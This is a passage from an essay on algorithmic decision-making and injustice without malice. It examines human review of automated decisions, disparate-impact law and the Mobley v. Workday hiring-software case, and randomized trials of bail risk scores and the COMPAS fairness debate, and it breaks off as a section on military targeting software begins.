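Defenders of human review can reply that most of the failures happen because reviewers work under bad conditions. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough understanding of the system and the case, control over their own conduct, and the right intentions. A reviewer with 1.2 seconds per claim lacks that understanding, and one who must stay within 1 per cent of a prediction lacks the power to change the outcome.

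The best evidence for this reply comes from a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff see a score from 1 to 20 for each report and decide whether to investigate. A technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some scores, and no one noticed at the time. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, which gave them information the software lacked, and they were allowed to disagree with the score.

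Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied the same hotline. Had the county followed the algorithm alone, the gap between the rates at which it investigated reports about Black and white children would have been 20 per cent. The staff's decisions reduced it to 9 per cent, the opposite of the effect expected from selective adherence. The smaller gap does not prove that the individual decisions were better, and one county with experienced staff is a narrow basis for a general law.

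The order in which reviewers work also matters. In an experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) made some participants think for themselves first, for instance by answering before they could see the AI's answer. These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who simply received the advice with an explanation, but still did so fairly often, and they liked these designs less. An insurer or ministry under pressure to save time has a strong reason to remove such a step.

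Green and his critics disagree less than it seems. Allegheny's results give an agency reason to think review can work, and the Cigna allegations show why a legal duty to have a reviewer is not enough. An agency could meet Green's demand for evidence by slipping files with known errors into its reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many they catch. Robodebt would have been easy to test this way, because payslips show whether a debt is real. For questions with no agreed right answer, such as how much help a frail person deserves, the agency could only compare its reviewers' decisions with those of people who judged the same files without seeing the computer's result.

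## Hiring software and discrimination without intent

Which applicants deserve an interview is another question with no agreed right answer, and many employers now leave part of it to software. Long before computers screened applicants, judges had to decide whether an employer can discriminate without meaning to. American law answers differently for two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means an unjustified difference in outcomes between protected groups, which can be unlawful whatever the employer intended.

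The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company, had openly confined Black workers at a plant in North Carolina to the lowest-paid department. It required a high school diploma for most of the better jobs, and on the day the Civil Rights Act took effect in 1965 it added two aptitude tests. In North Carolina, 34 per cent of white men had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of Black men. White employees who had joined before the diploma rule were doing the same jobs well without a diploma.

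The lower courts had found no discriminatory purpose, despite the suspicious timing of the new tests, and the company paid most of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish school. The Supreme Court held that the company's motives did not matter. The requirements kept out far more Black workers than white ones, and the company could not show that they were related to doing the jobs.

Five years later, in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Court declined to read the same rule into the Constitution. Black applicants to the police in Washington, DC, failed a verbal test about four times as often as white applicants. An American employer can break employment law without intending to discriminate, but the Court held that a government violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection only if it acts with a discriminatory purpose. It feared that people could otherwise challenge many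 tax, welfare and licensing laws that weigh more heavily on poorer groups.

In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Court explained that purpose means acting "because of", not merely "in spite of", the effect on a group. This resembles the earlier distinction between malice and knowledge, but even deliberate discrimination can occur without malice, because intending to treat people differently isn't the same as wishing them harm. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer made women pay more into its pension fund because women on average live longer. The employer was right about the averages and had nothing against women, but it lost because it had judged each woman by the average for women.

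In European law, the counterpart of disparate impact is called indirect discrimination. It occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. American employers have a similar defence if a requirement is related to the job and necessary for the business. Applicants can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less harmful alternative that would have worked as well.

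### The four-fifths rule

American employers often start with a simple calculation from 1978 federal guidelines to judge whether a difference in outcomes is large enough to need justifying. They divide the pass rate of the less successful group by that of the most successful one. If 60 of 100 applicants in one group pass a screening test and 42 of 100 in another do, the ratio is 0.7.

0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70

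The result is below the four-fifths (0.80) guideline, so it counts as a warning of disparate impact. The second group would have needed 48 passes to reach the guideline.

The rule is crude because it ignores the number of applicants. If 6 of 10 people pass in one group and 4 of 10 in the other, the ratio is 0.67, but chance could easily produce that. With 100 people in each group, chance would produce a difference as large as the one between 60 and 42 only once or twice in a hundred trials. If 6,000 of 10,000 pass in one group and 5,400 of 10,000 in the other, the ratio of 0.90 easily satisfies the rule, although chance can't plausibly explain the difference and 600 fewer people in the second group get an interview. Courts therefore also consider statistical significance, which matters for software that processes millions of applications.

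The calculation also does not show why the groups differ or whether the difference is justified. It is only one of several measures of fairness, which can conflict.

### How a program can disadvantage a group without its label

The Dutch benefits office gave its risk model an indicator for nationality, but a program can have a similar effect without one if it uses a proxy. A proxy is information that tends to go with membership of a group. For example, gaps in work history can be a proxy for sex, since women more often stop work to raise children.

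In an invented example, 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and 60 of each would pass a fair skills test. The employer's software first removes everyone with an employment gap of more than a year.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Removed for a long gap | 40 | 10 |
| Remaining | 60 | 90 |
| Pass the skills test (60 per cent) | 36 | 54 |

The ratio is 36 to 54, or 0.67. The filter rejected 24 capable women and 6 capable men, although the software holds no record of anyone's sex. The employer might be able to justify the filter if people with long gaps did the job worse, but in the example they are as skilled as everyone else, so the employer can't use that justification. The filter would also reject people who had stopped work for cancer treatment.

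In that example somebody chose the filter. When a program learns from past decisions, it can end up with a similar rule that nobody chose:

1. The employer supplies the records of past applicants and marks the ones it hired.
2. The program finds the features that distinguish them from the rest. If recruiters used to pass over people returning from a career break, an unbroken work history will be one of these features.
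3. It scores new applicants by how closely they resemble the people hired before.
4. Recruiters interview the applicants with high scores and hire some of them.
5. Those hires become examples for the next version of the program.

In The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, the lawyer Anthony May imagines a company whose executives all went to Ivy League colleges and played lacrosse. A program trained on their careers will associate those traits with success. Deleting sex or race from the training data does not prevent discrimination, because the remaining data carry much of the same information. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental program that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

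The decision to have hiring software treat resemblance to past employees as merit is a moral judgment, though the designers may never have seen it as one.

If the software only copies what recruiters were already doing, the second condition may fail within a single company. But when many employers use the same program, an applicant can no longer escape one recruiter's prejudice by applying elsewhere. Suppose ten employers each reject half of all capable applicants. If they decide independently, about one capable applicant in a thousand will be rejected by all ten. If they all use one program with the same standard, half will be rejected by all ten. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that shutting the same people out across many employers is a moral problem even when the program's choices are arbitrary rather than biased.

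### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is the most prominent attempt to prove such discrimination in court. Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, an African American man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) sets out his allegations. He alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and been rejected for all of them. One of the jobs closely matched contract work he was already doing for that employer. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

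Workday objected that Mobley had not told the employers his race or age. Judge Rita Lin found it plausible that Workday's tools could detect both, because he had listed his 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men.

Workday mainly argued that it only supplies software and that employers decide whom to hire. Lin replied that the law covers an employer's "agent" as well as the employer. If Mobley was right, employers had delegated to Workday the task of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. Lin saw no legal difference between delegating that task to software and to a person. But the maker of a spreadsheet would not be liable if an employer used it to sort applicants by date of birth, because the employer would have chosen the criterion.

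At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that sells a tool it knows screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, to employers who don't know this. Workday's lawyer accepted that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless the employer knew what was happening. Lin reasoned that if the vendor were exempt too, apparently nobody would be liable. The vendor would plainly deserve blame, so this would be a gap in the law rather than what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

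Lin dismissed the claims that Workday itself had intentionally discriminated. Mobley argued that the company knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but under the case law Lin applied, knowing about such effects is not the same as intending them. She let the disparate impact claims continue.

In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed people aged 40 and over to join an age discrimination claim if Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened their applications and had not recommended them. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes one of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, which compares an application with the job advertisement and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday denied that this was a recommendation. It also warned that hundreds of millions of people might join, because employers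 had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period. Lin answered that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

She also held that applicants could seek an order to stop the practice without showing they were qualified for the jobs. The injury they alleged was having to compete on unequal terms, and an applicant who would have lost a fair competition can suffer that injury too.

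The plaintiffs then added claims under California law and a claim by Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has had cancer. Lin dismissed Hughes's claim in March 2026 because the complaint did not explain how the software could have detected her conditions. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Heather Bussing agreed that screening tools were unlikely to reveal cancer or asthma. The plaintiffs rewrote the claim, alleging that the tools could detect signs such as medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery.

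On 22 June 2026 Lin let that claim proceed. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, she also allowed the California claims, even for applicants living elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from its Californian headquarters. Workday could be directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers were liable too. She rejected a new claim of bias against Asian Americans, which the plaintiffs had added without permission. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on whether the age discrimination law lets job applicants sue over disparate impact.

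### What the plaintiffs have not proved

These rulings establish only that the plaintiffs' account would be unlawful if it were true. No court has found that Workday's tools disadvantaged any group, and the company calls the claims false. It told HR Dive that its technology "looks only at job qualifications" and that it rigorously tests its products for bias. Screening only for qualifications could still have a disparate impact, though, since Duke Power could have said the same about its diploma rule.

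Mobley's rejections are weaker evidence than they first appear. If he had a 5 per cent chance of an interview each time, independently of the others, the chance of getting no interviews in 100 applications would be under 1 per cent. If he had a 2 per cent chance each time, it would be about 13 per cent. A rejection in the middle of the night suggests that a computer sent it, but the computer may have been applying a requirement the employer had set, which would make Workday more like the maker of the spreadsheet.

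In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them sue on behalf of all affected applicants. They argue that Workday's tools rely on past hiring data and apply shared screening logic across employers, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. In its filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features using different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on. It also says that for most people in the group there is no evidence that the AI scored them.

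Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If older applicants do just as badly without the software, it probably isn't the cause, but a list of rejections can't show whether they do, because it doesn't give success rates for older and younger applicants to similar jobs. Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it.

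Workday's own tests might help to settle the question, but the plaintiffs cannot see the data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that attorney–client privilege protects it. Without such protection, companies might test less for fear of giving their opponents evidence. But the protection also prevents outsiders from checking Workday's results.

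Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, criticises the defence that employers make the hiring decisions. She argues that institutions give whichever account makes someone or something else responsible for a decision. Air Canada told a tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, while Workday says that people make the decisions. Deliberately using technology to avoid responsibility is a form of agency laundering, but Workday's account may be true, depending on what recruiters do with the scores. A recruiter with 20 applications can also read those marked "low", but one with 2,000 may never open them.

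Lin plans to hear both requests on 9 March 2027. The case cannot count as meeting the first two conditions until somebody shows that the tools disadvantaged a group without justification. The third condition would probably be the easiest to meet, since the plaintiffs' remaining claims do not depend on whether anyone wished them harm.

### The order against disparate-impact enforcement

The federal government no longer supports disparate impact, the legal theory behind these claims. On 23 April 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the order directed the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, to stop using the theory.

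The order argues that disparate-impact law treats almost any difference between groups as discrimination, even when nobody intended it and everyone had the same opportunity. It says employers have to consider race and balance their workforces by it to avoid ruinous lawsuits. According to the order, this prevents them from hiring on merit and violates the constitutional principle that the law should treat people as individuals.

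The order overstates how easily an employer can lose, because a difference in outcomes is lawful if a job-related need justifies it. Its point about incentives is sounder, since an employer trying to avoid a disparate-impact claim can end up discriminating deliberately. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates and the city feared such a claim. The Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against those who passed.

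With software, the remedy need not favour anyone. In the invented example, the employer could drop the filter for gaps and apply the skills test to all 200 applicants. The employer would need to know which applicants were women to discover the problem, but not to decide whom to interview.

Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination law in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still bring disparate impact claims. But they have to gather the evidence and pay for the case themselves, and many applicants do not know that software assessed them.

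### Whether wrongful discrimination needs a guilty mind

Philosophers disagree about whether discrimination without prejudice is wrong in itself. According to mental-state theories, discrimination is wrong because of the attitudes of the person who discriminates. Richard Arneson holds in *What Is Wrongful Discrimination?* (2006) that discrimination is wrong in itself when it comes from unwarranted animus or prejudice. Benjamin Eidelson argues in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) that the characteristic wrong of discrimination is disrespect, which includes giving too little weight to someone's interests or failing to treat them as an individual.

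In harm-based theories, discrimination is wrong because of its effects on the victims. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Born Free and Equal?* (2014) that discrimination is wrong when it makes people worse off than they should have been, and that harm to those who are already badly off counts for more. Deborah Hellman instead argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, which depends on what an act means in its social setting, regardless of what the person doing it intends.

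Suppose a woman who spent 18 months in cancer treatment applies for a job she could do well. A program trained on past hires gives her a low score because of the gap in her work history, and the recruiter interviews other people. None of the people involved, including the programmer, the vendor, the employer and the recruiter, is prejudiced against people who have been ill.

On Arneson's view, none of them has wrongfully discriminated against her, although the decision may have been foolish or otherwise unfair. If prejudiced recruiters made the earlier decisions, they did wrong, and the program has passed on the effects to someone they never met. Eidelson's theory can cover more cases, because a vendor that noticed the low scores of people with medical gaps and did not care would be showing disrespect. On Lippert-Rasmussen's view, the woman has a complaint even if everyone was careful, provided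 that a fairer method was available and would not have harmed others more than it helped her. Hellman would ask whether sorting people by career gaps marks those who have been ill as inferior, which a score that nobody outside the company sees may not do.

Harm-based theories of discrimination have trouble explaining why harmless bigotry is wrong. If an employer rejects a man because he is Black, and the man finds a better job the next day, he may be no worse off, yet most people would say the employer wronged him. A defender of these theories can condemn the employer's character, but that seems to leave out the man's own complaint.

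Mental-state theories have the opposite problem because they can reward ignorance. A company that never compares its results by group will never learn of a disparity, and so can't be accused of ignoring one. Eidelson could reply that refusing to look is itself disrespectful when the risk is well known. This reply works for reckless and negligent companies, but not for a company that tested carefully and still missed the effect.

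Someone who accepts a mental-state theory can still call the woman's treatment unjust. Young, who told the story of Sandy, preferred to keep the word "discrimination" for deliberate exclusion. She described the rest as oppression, which she thought could arise from ordinary practices without anyone intending it. So the first condition, that there was an injustice, doesn't depend on which theory of discrimination is right.

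The choice of theory matters more for what the woman may claim and from whom. American law on race and sex discrimination in employment draws on both theories. Applicants who prove only disparate impact can receive back pay and a court order to stop the practice, but they must prove intentional discrimination to receive compensation for distress or punitive damages.

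## Bail and sentencing scores compared with judges

Duke Power's managers shut out Black workers without any software, and an algorithm's mistakes look different when compared with those of the people it would replace. The fullest comparison comes from American criminal courts, because many judges now see a score that estimates the risk that a person will miss a court date or commit another crime.

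Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the person may go home until the case is over. The judge can accept a promise to return, demand a deposit called cash bail, or order detention. People who cannot raise the deposit wait in jail. The person is still legally innocent, so the main grounds for jail are the risks that they will flee or commit a crime if released. Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang found in 2018 that being jailed before trial makes people more likely to plead guilty.

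### When refusing the software is the injustice

Two judges can treat the same defendant differently, and judges as a group can treat one race more harshly. New York City judges released white defendants at a higher rate than Black defendants, and David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull estimated in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022) that about two-thirds of that gap did not reflect differences in risk.

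If an instrument predicts better than these judges do, a court that used it could jail fewer people without any increase in crime, so a court that refuses it jails more people than it needs to. A chief judge who turns it down after reading the evidence can't claim ignorance, but may sincerely respect judicial tradition and wish defendants well. Refusing to delegate can therefore also cause injustice without malice.

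*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) presents the modern form of this argument. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a program on New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013, then simulated letting it choose whom to jail. In the simulation, the city could have reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law told bail judges to consider. The simulation also suggested that these gains were possible while reducing racial disparities.

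Comparing the program with judges is difficult because nobody knows what the people in jail would have done if judges had released them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decision determines which outcomes they can observe. They can estimate the missing outcomes from released people with the same age, charge and record, but the judge may have seen something that the records omit. If a man threatened a witness in the courtroom, he is more dangerous than others with the same file, and a simulation that treats him like them will overstate the program's advantage.

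Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this by using the fact that New York assigned cases to judges more or less at random:

1. Lenient and strict judges therefore received similar defendants.
2. The researchers took the people whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes they knew.
3. They had the program pick the riskiest of these people to jail, until it was jailing as large a share as the strict judges did.
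4. They compared the crime that remained with the crime under the strict judges.

The program did better than the strict judges. This is good evidence that judges often jailed the wrong people, but it can't confirm the full estimates, which also involve people whom even lenient judges jailed.

Other comparisons are less favourable to software. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research from 2010 to 2025, describes the results of comparing algorithms with people as mixed. Most of the scores that courts use come from older and simpler statistical methods than Kleinberg's program. A common measure of their quality is the chance that a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The review cites a range of 0.64 to 0.73 for six instruments used before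 trial.

### What happened when judges saw the scores

Courts give the score to a judge who can ignore it, whereas a simulation replaces the judge with the score. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report what they believe was the first randomised trial of such a score with real judges. Court staff in Dane County, Wisconsin, calculated the Public Safety Assessment for every case, but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even.

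The assessment uses the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history, but not their race or sex. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime, and a warning flag for violent crime. A local formula then turns these into a recommendation, such as release or cash bail.

In the first 1,891 cases, seeing the assessment had little overall effect on judges' decisions or on what arrested people did next. It may have made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores, but it had no substantial effect on racial differences.

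Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used a slightly updated version of the same data to test whether seeing the score improved judges' decisions. Randomisation helps with the missing outcomes because both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If judges who see the score release more of these people, they must be imposing bail on fewer of them, even though nobody can identify the individuals. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judges' error rate, but they present this result as an illustration of their method rather than as conclusive, because the data covered only about 40 per cent of the trial's cases.

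A larger trial has since tested the same assessment in four Utah counties. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 cases. The percentages below are calculated from the case counts and shares that the two studies report.

| | Dane County, score hidden | Dane County, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation was against simple release | 36.5% | 35.3% | 34.0% | 35.9% |
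| Judge refused simple release | 25.2% | 25.6% | 81.7% | 76.4% |
| Judge's decision differed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% | 57.7% | 51.7% |

The assessments recommended against simple release for about a third of people in both Dane County and Utah. Judges refused it to a quarter of people in Dane County and about four-fifths in Utah. This gap is very large, though it is not an exact measure of inconsistency because the two places had different defendants, procedures and local formulas. The same assessment can therefore look harsh or merciful depending on the judges it is compared with. If judges in Dane County had followed every recommendation, they would have demanded cash bail more often, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found that many of the extra demands would have fallen on people who would have behaved well anyway. In Utah, following the recommendations would have spared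 thousands of people a demand for cash.

Judges in both trials moved only a little towards the recommendations. When the recommendation was release, Utah judges set bail in about 80 per cent of cases if they could not see it and about 72 per cent if they could. The judges deferred much less than the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions.

Older statewide studies found the same reluctance. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that judges changed how they set bail at first but gradually returned to their old habits. Releases rose only slightly, and missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for a Black defendant than for a similar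 white defendant.

Virginia gives judges risk scores when they sentence people for certain felonies. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient with young people, who are among the most likely to reoffend. This leniency is a mistake if the only aim of a sentence is to prevent crime, but many judges think a 19-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old for the same offence, and no prediction can show that they are wrong. Studies that count every departure from the score as an error therefore exaggerate how badly judges predict.

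Some departures from an algorithm's recommendations are errors. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm. When overriding it, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than chance. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked.

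Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that scores have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing. This disappoints those who hoped the scores would greatly reduce the number of people in jail. It also makes bail scores a weaker example of injustice through delegation, because judges who override them in a quarter or half of cases have not delegated their judgment. Some judges may still defer to the scores in particular cases, which averages cannot show.

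### The moral choice inside a score

Like the eight-week limit on rent arrears, the cut-off for a risk score is a moral choice. If a court jails everyone with at least a 20 per cent chance of reoffending, it will jail many people who would have done nothing. If it raises the cut-off to 60 per cent, it will release many who go on to commit crimes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that evidence cannot settle this choice, because the choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

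The trials' conclusions depend heavily on how much harm one attributes to cash bail. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues preferred judges to the assessment alone if needlessly demanding bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then missed court. Below that figure, the data did not clearly favour either. In Utah, Imai and colleagues found that the decisions of judges who saw the assessment looked better as the analysis gave more weight to the harm of cash bail. Someone who thinks bail does little harm could reach the opposite conclusion from the same 9,855 cases.

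Even a perfect estimate of risk does not show whether bail would reduce that risk. Suppose two men each have a 30 per cent chance of missing court. One forgets appointments, and a deposit would make him remember. The other has no way of getting to the courthouse, so a deposit would take his money without making him more likely to appear. They receive the same score because it estimates only what happens on release. Imai and colleagues propose replacing such scores with "triage scores", which would also account for the effect of bail. Officials would have to put explicit values on an unnecessary demand for bail and a preventable crime.

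Another choice is about fairness between groups. For example, a score might flag some people in two groups of 100 as likely to reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 20% (10 of 50) | 5% (4 of 80) |

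In both groups, a flag is equally likely to be correct, and the score flags 80 per cent of those who reoffend. But people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

Courts in several states use COMPAS, a commercial risk score. *Machine Bias* (2016), by the news organisation ProPublica, compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended in the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9 per cent of Black defendants and 23.5 per cent of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the scores were equally reliable for both races. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended. Both sets of figures were correct, but ProPublica measured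 how often people who did not reoffend had been scored as medium or high risk, while Northpointe measured how often people with those scores reoffended.

In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), Alexandra Chouldechova showed that no adjustment could have satisfied both sides. For any score, three quantities determine the share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags:

share wrongly flagged = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − r) ÷ r] × c

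Here p is the share of the group who reoffend, r is the share of flags that are right, and c is the share of reoffenders whom the score catches. In the example, r and c are both 0.8 in each group, and only p differs:

Group A: (0.5 ÷ 0.5) × (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × 0.8 = 0.20

Group B: (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × 0.8 = 0.05

So if groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score that is equally reliable for each group and catches equal shares of their reoffenders must wrongly flag a larger share of the people who would not reoffend in one group. To equalise those shares, the court could flag 12 more people in group B who would not reoffend. This would raise B's rate of wrong flags to 20 per cent, but only half of B's flags would then be correct, and the extra flags would prevent no crime. Alternatively, the court could flag fewer people in group A, but it would then miss more of those who reoffend.

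The same mathematical limits apply to human judges, as they do to any imperfect prediction. Errors are easier to count with a score, which is a real advantage, because a judge's errors are scattered across thousands of separate decisions. But a court that adopts a score without asking which errors it equalizes across groups has made a moral choice without noticing, and that choice may have a disparate impact.

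The figures for reoffending may also be unfair. Researchers usually count new arrests, because nobody has a record of every crime. If police patrol group A's neighbourhoods more heavily, some of the difference between 50 and 20 comes from policing. The score will then count heavier policing as a sign of danger, much as the health program used spending as a measure of need. Missed court dates are less affected, since the court itself records them.

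### A decision someone takes on themselves

Even a more accurate score with none of these faults would not answer one complaint made by Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to prison after seeing his COMPAS score. Loomis argued that he had a right to an individual sentence, not one based on what groups of people do. In 2016 the state's supreme court ruled against him, but said that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

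The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), develops it into an argument about dignity:

1. A judge has duties to the particular defendant in the courtroom, as a doctor has to a patient.
2. These include what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, which people are entitled to simply as moral agents.
3. Showing this respect in a grave decision requires someone to make the decision their own, aware of what it will mean for this person's life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight.
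4. Software can't do this, because it has no self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability.
5. A defendant whom software sentences, or whose judge merely reports its result, therefore misses something the court owed them, even if every expert would have chosen the same sentence.

She adds that delegation harms those who delegate. A judge who has to impose a harsh penalty in person may begin to doubt the law behind it, and a society that automates sentencing loses some of these chances to question its laws.

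*Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) argues that responsible people must be able to account for their reasons, and that it is wrong to use technology to block the demand for reasons. A court could meet this concern by openly explaining why it relies on a score. Susienka's objection would remain, because a court can give a good explanation for using the software without making a judgment about the defendant.

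If she is right, an accurate automated sentence could meet all three conditions. The delegation itself would be unjust, even if nobody wished the defendant harm. But this kind of injustice is much more disputed than that of a false debt.

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) asked people about invented cases, including some in which software refused someone a loan or a promotion. Participants raised indignity and crude generalisation as concerns, although considering that a machine had decided sometimes eased these concerns. None of the cases involved a court, where the stakes are higher.

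A defender of scores can reply that human judges often fail to give the respect Susienka describes. In the Utah trial, judges made the first bail decision from an electronic file, without seeing the defendant or hearing from the defendant or a lawyer. A judge who spends two minutes on such a file bears little of the moral burden of the decision, so automating it would remove little. Susienka could answer that this is a reason to hold proper hearings.

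Judges also generalise. A judge who refuses bail because the defendant has missed court twice before is relying on what people with that record tend to do. Susienka writes, "I deserve a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me," but she goes too far in claiming that probability tells us nothing about an individual case. A patient who is told she has a 90 per cent chance of surviving an operation learns something important about her own prospects. The defendant can fairly ask the judge to listen as well to what makes his case different, such as a hospital stay that explains both absences.

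Susienka doubts that a human override would solve the problem, because she expects judges to use it rarely. The bail trials are evidence against this, since judges there often departed from the recommendation. Her worry fits judges less well than it fits the insurance doctors who allegedly spent 1.2 seconds on a claim.

The objection that is hardest for Susienka to answer concerns the people who would be jailed. Suppose that judges needlessly jail 100 people a month and that a program would needlessly jail 60. Insisting on judges would then mean needlessly jailing 40 more people a month so that a human being can take responsibility for the decision. Most arrested people, not knowing whether they would be among the 40, would probably choose the program. Susienka accepts that people who have suffered biased treatment may prefer a machine and should perhaps have one, and that delegation may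 sometimes be the best option in an unjust world. She concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in some grave cases, and that the public should debate which ones.

Her argument is stronger for sentencing than for bail. A sentence is a judgment about what a person deserves, and a forecast of rearrest can't settle that, however accurate it is. Much of a bail decision is a forecast, so there is a stronger case for using a more accurate one. Even for bail, a court could release everyone with a low score automatically and require a judge to hear anyone else before sending them to jail. Nobody would then be jailed without a person deciding it, and those released would lose little by not having a hearing. But judges who saw only people with high scores might come to assume the worst of them.

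## Target selection in Gaza and Iran

An army that uses software to choose targets delegates, among other things, the judgment of whom it may kill. A defendant can ask a court to review a bail decision, but people on a military target list usually don't know they are on it, and nobody can undo a strike.

Targeting software combines information from sources such as satellites, drones, intercepted calls and informants to propose people or buildings to attack. Some programs also rank the proposals, suggest a weapon or estimate how many bystanders are nearby. An officer then approves or rejects each target. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further approval. As far as anyone has reported, people decided whether to approve the targets proposed by the systems used in Gaza and Iran.

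### What the law leaves to the commander

Under the rule of distinction, commanders may aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian losses would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Commanders must also take precautions, including doing everything feasible to verify the target and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets out these rules and adds that attackers must presume a school is civilian if in doubt. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but its main rules are also customary law, which binds every state.

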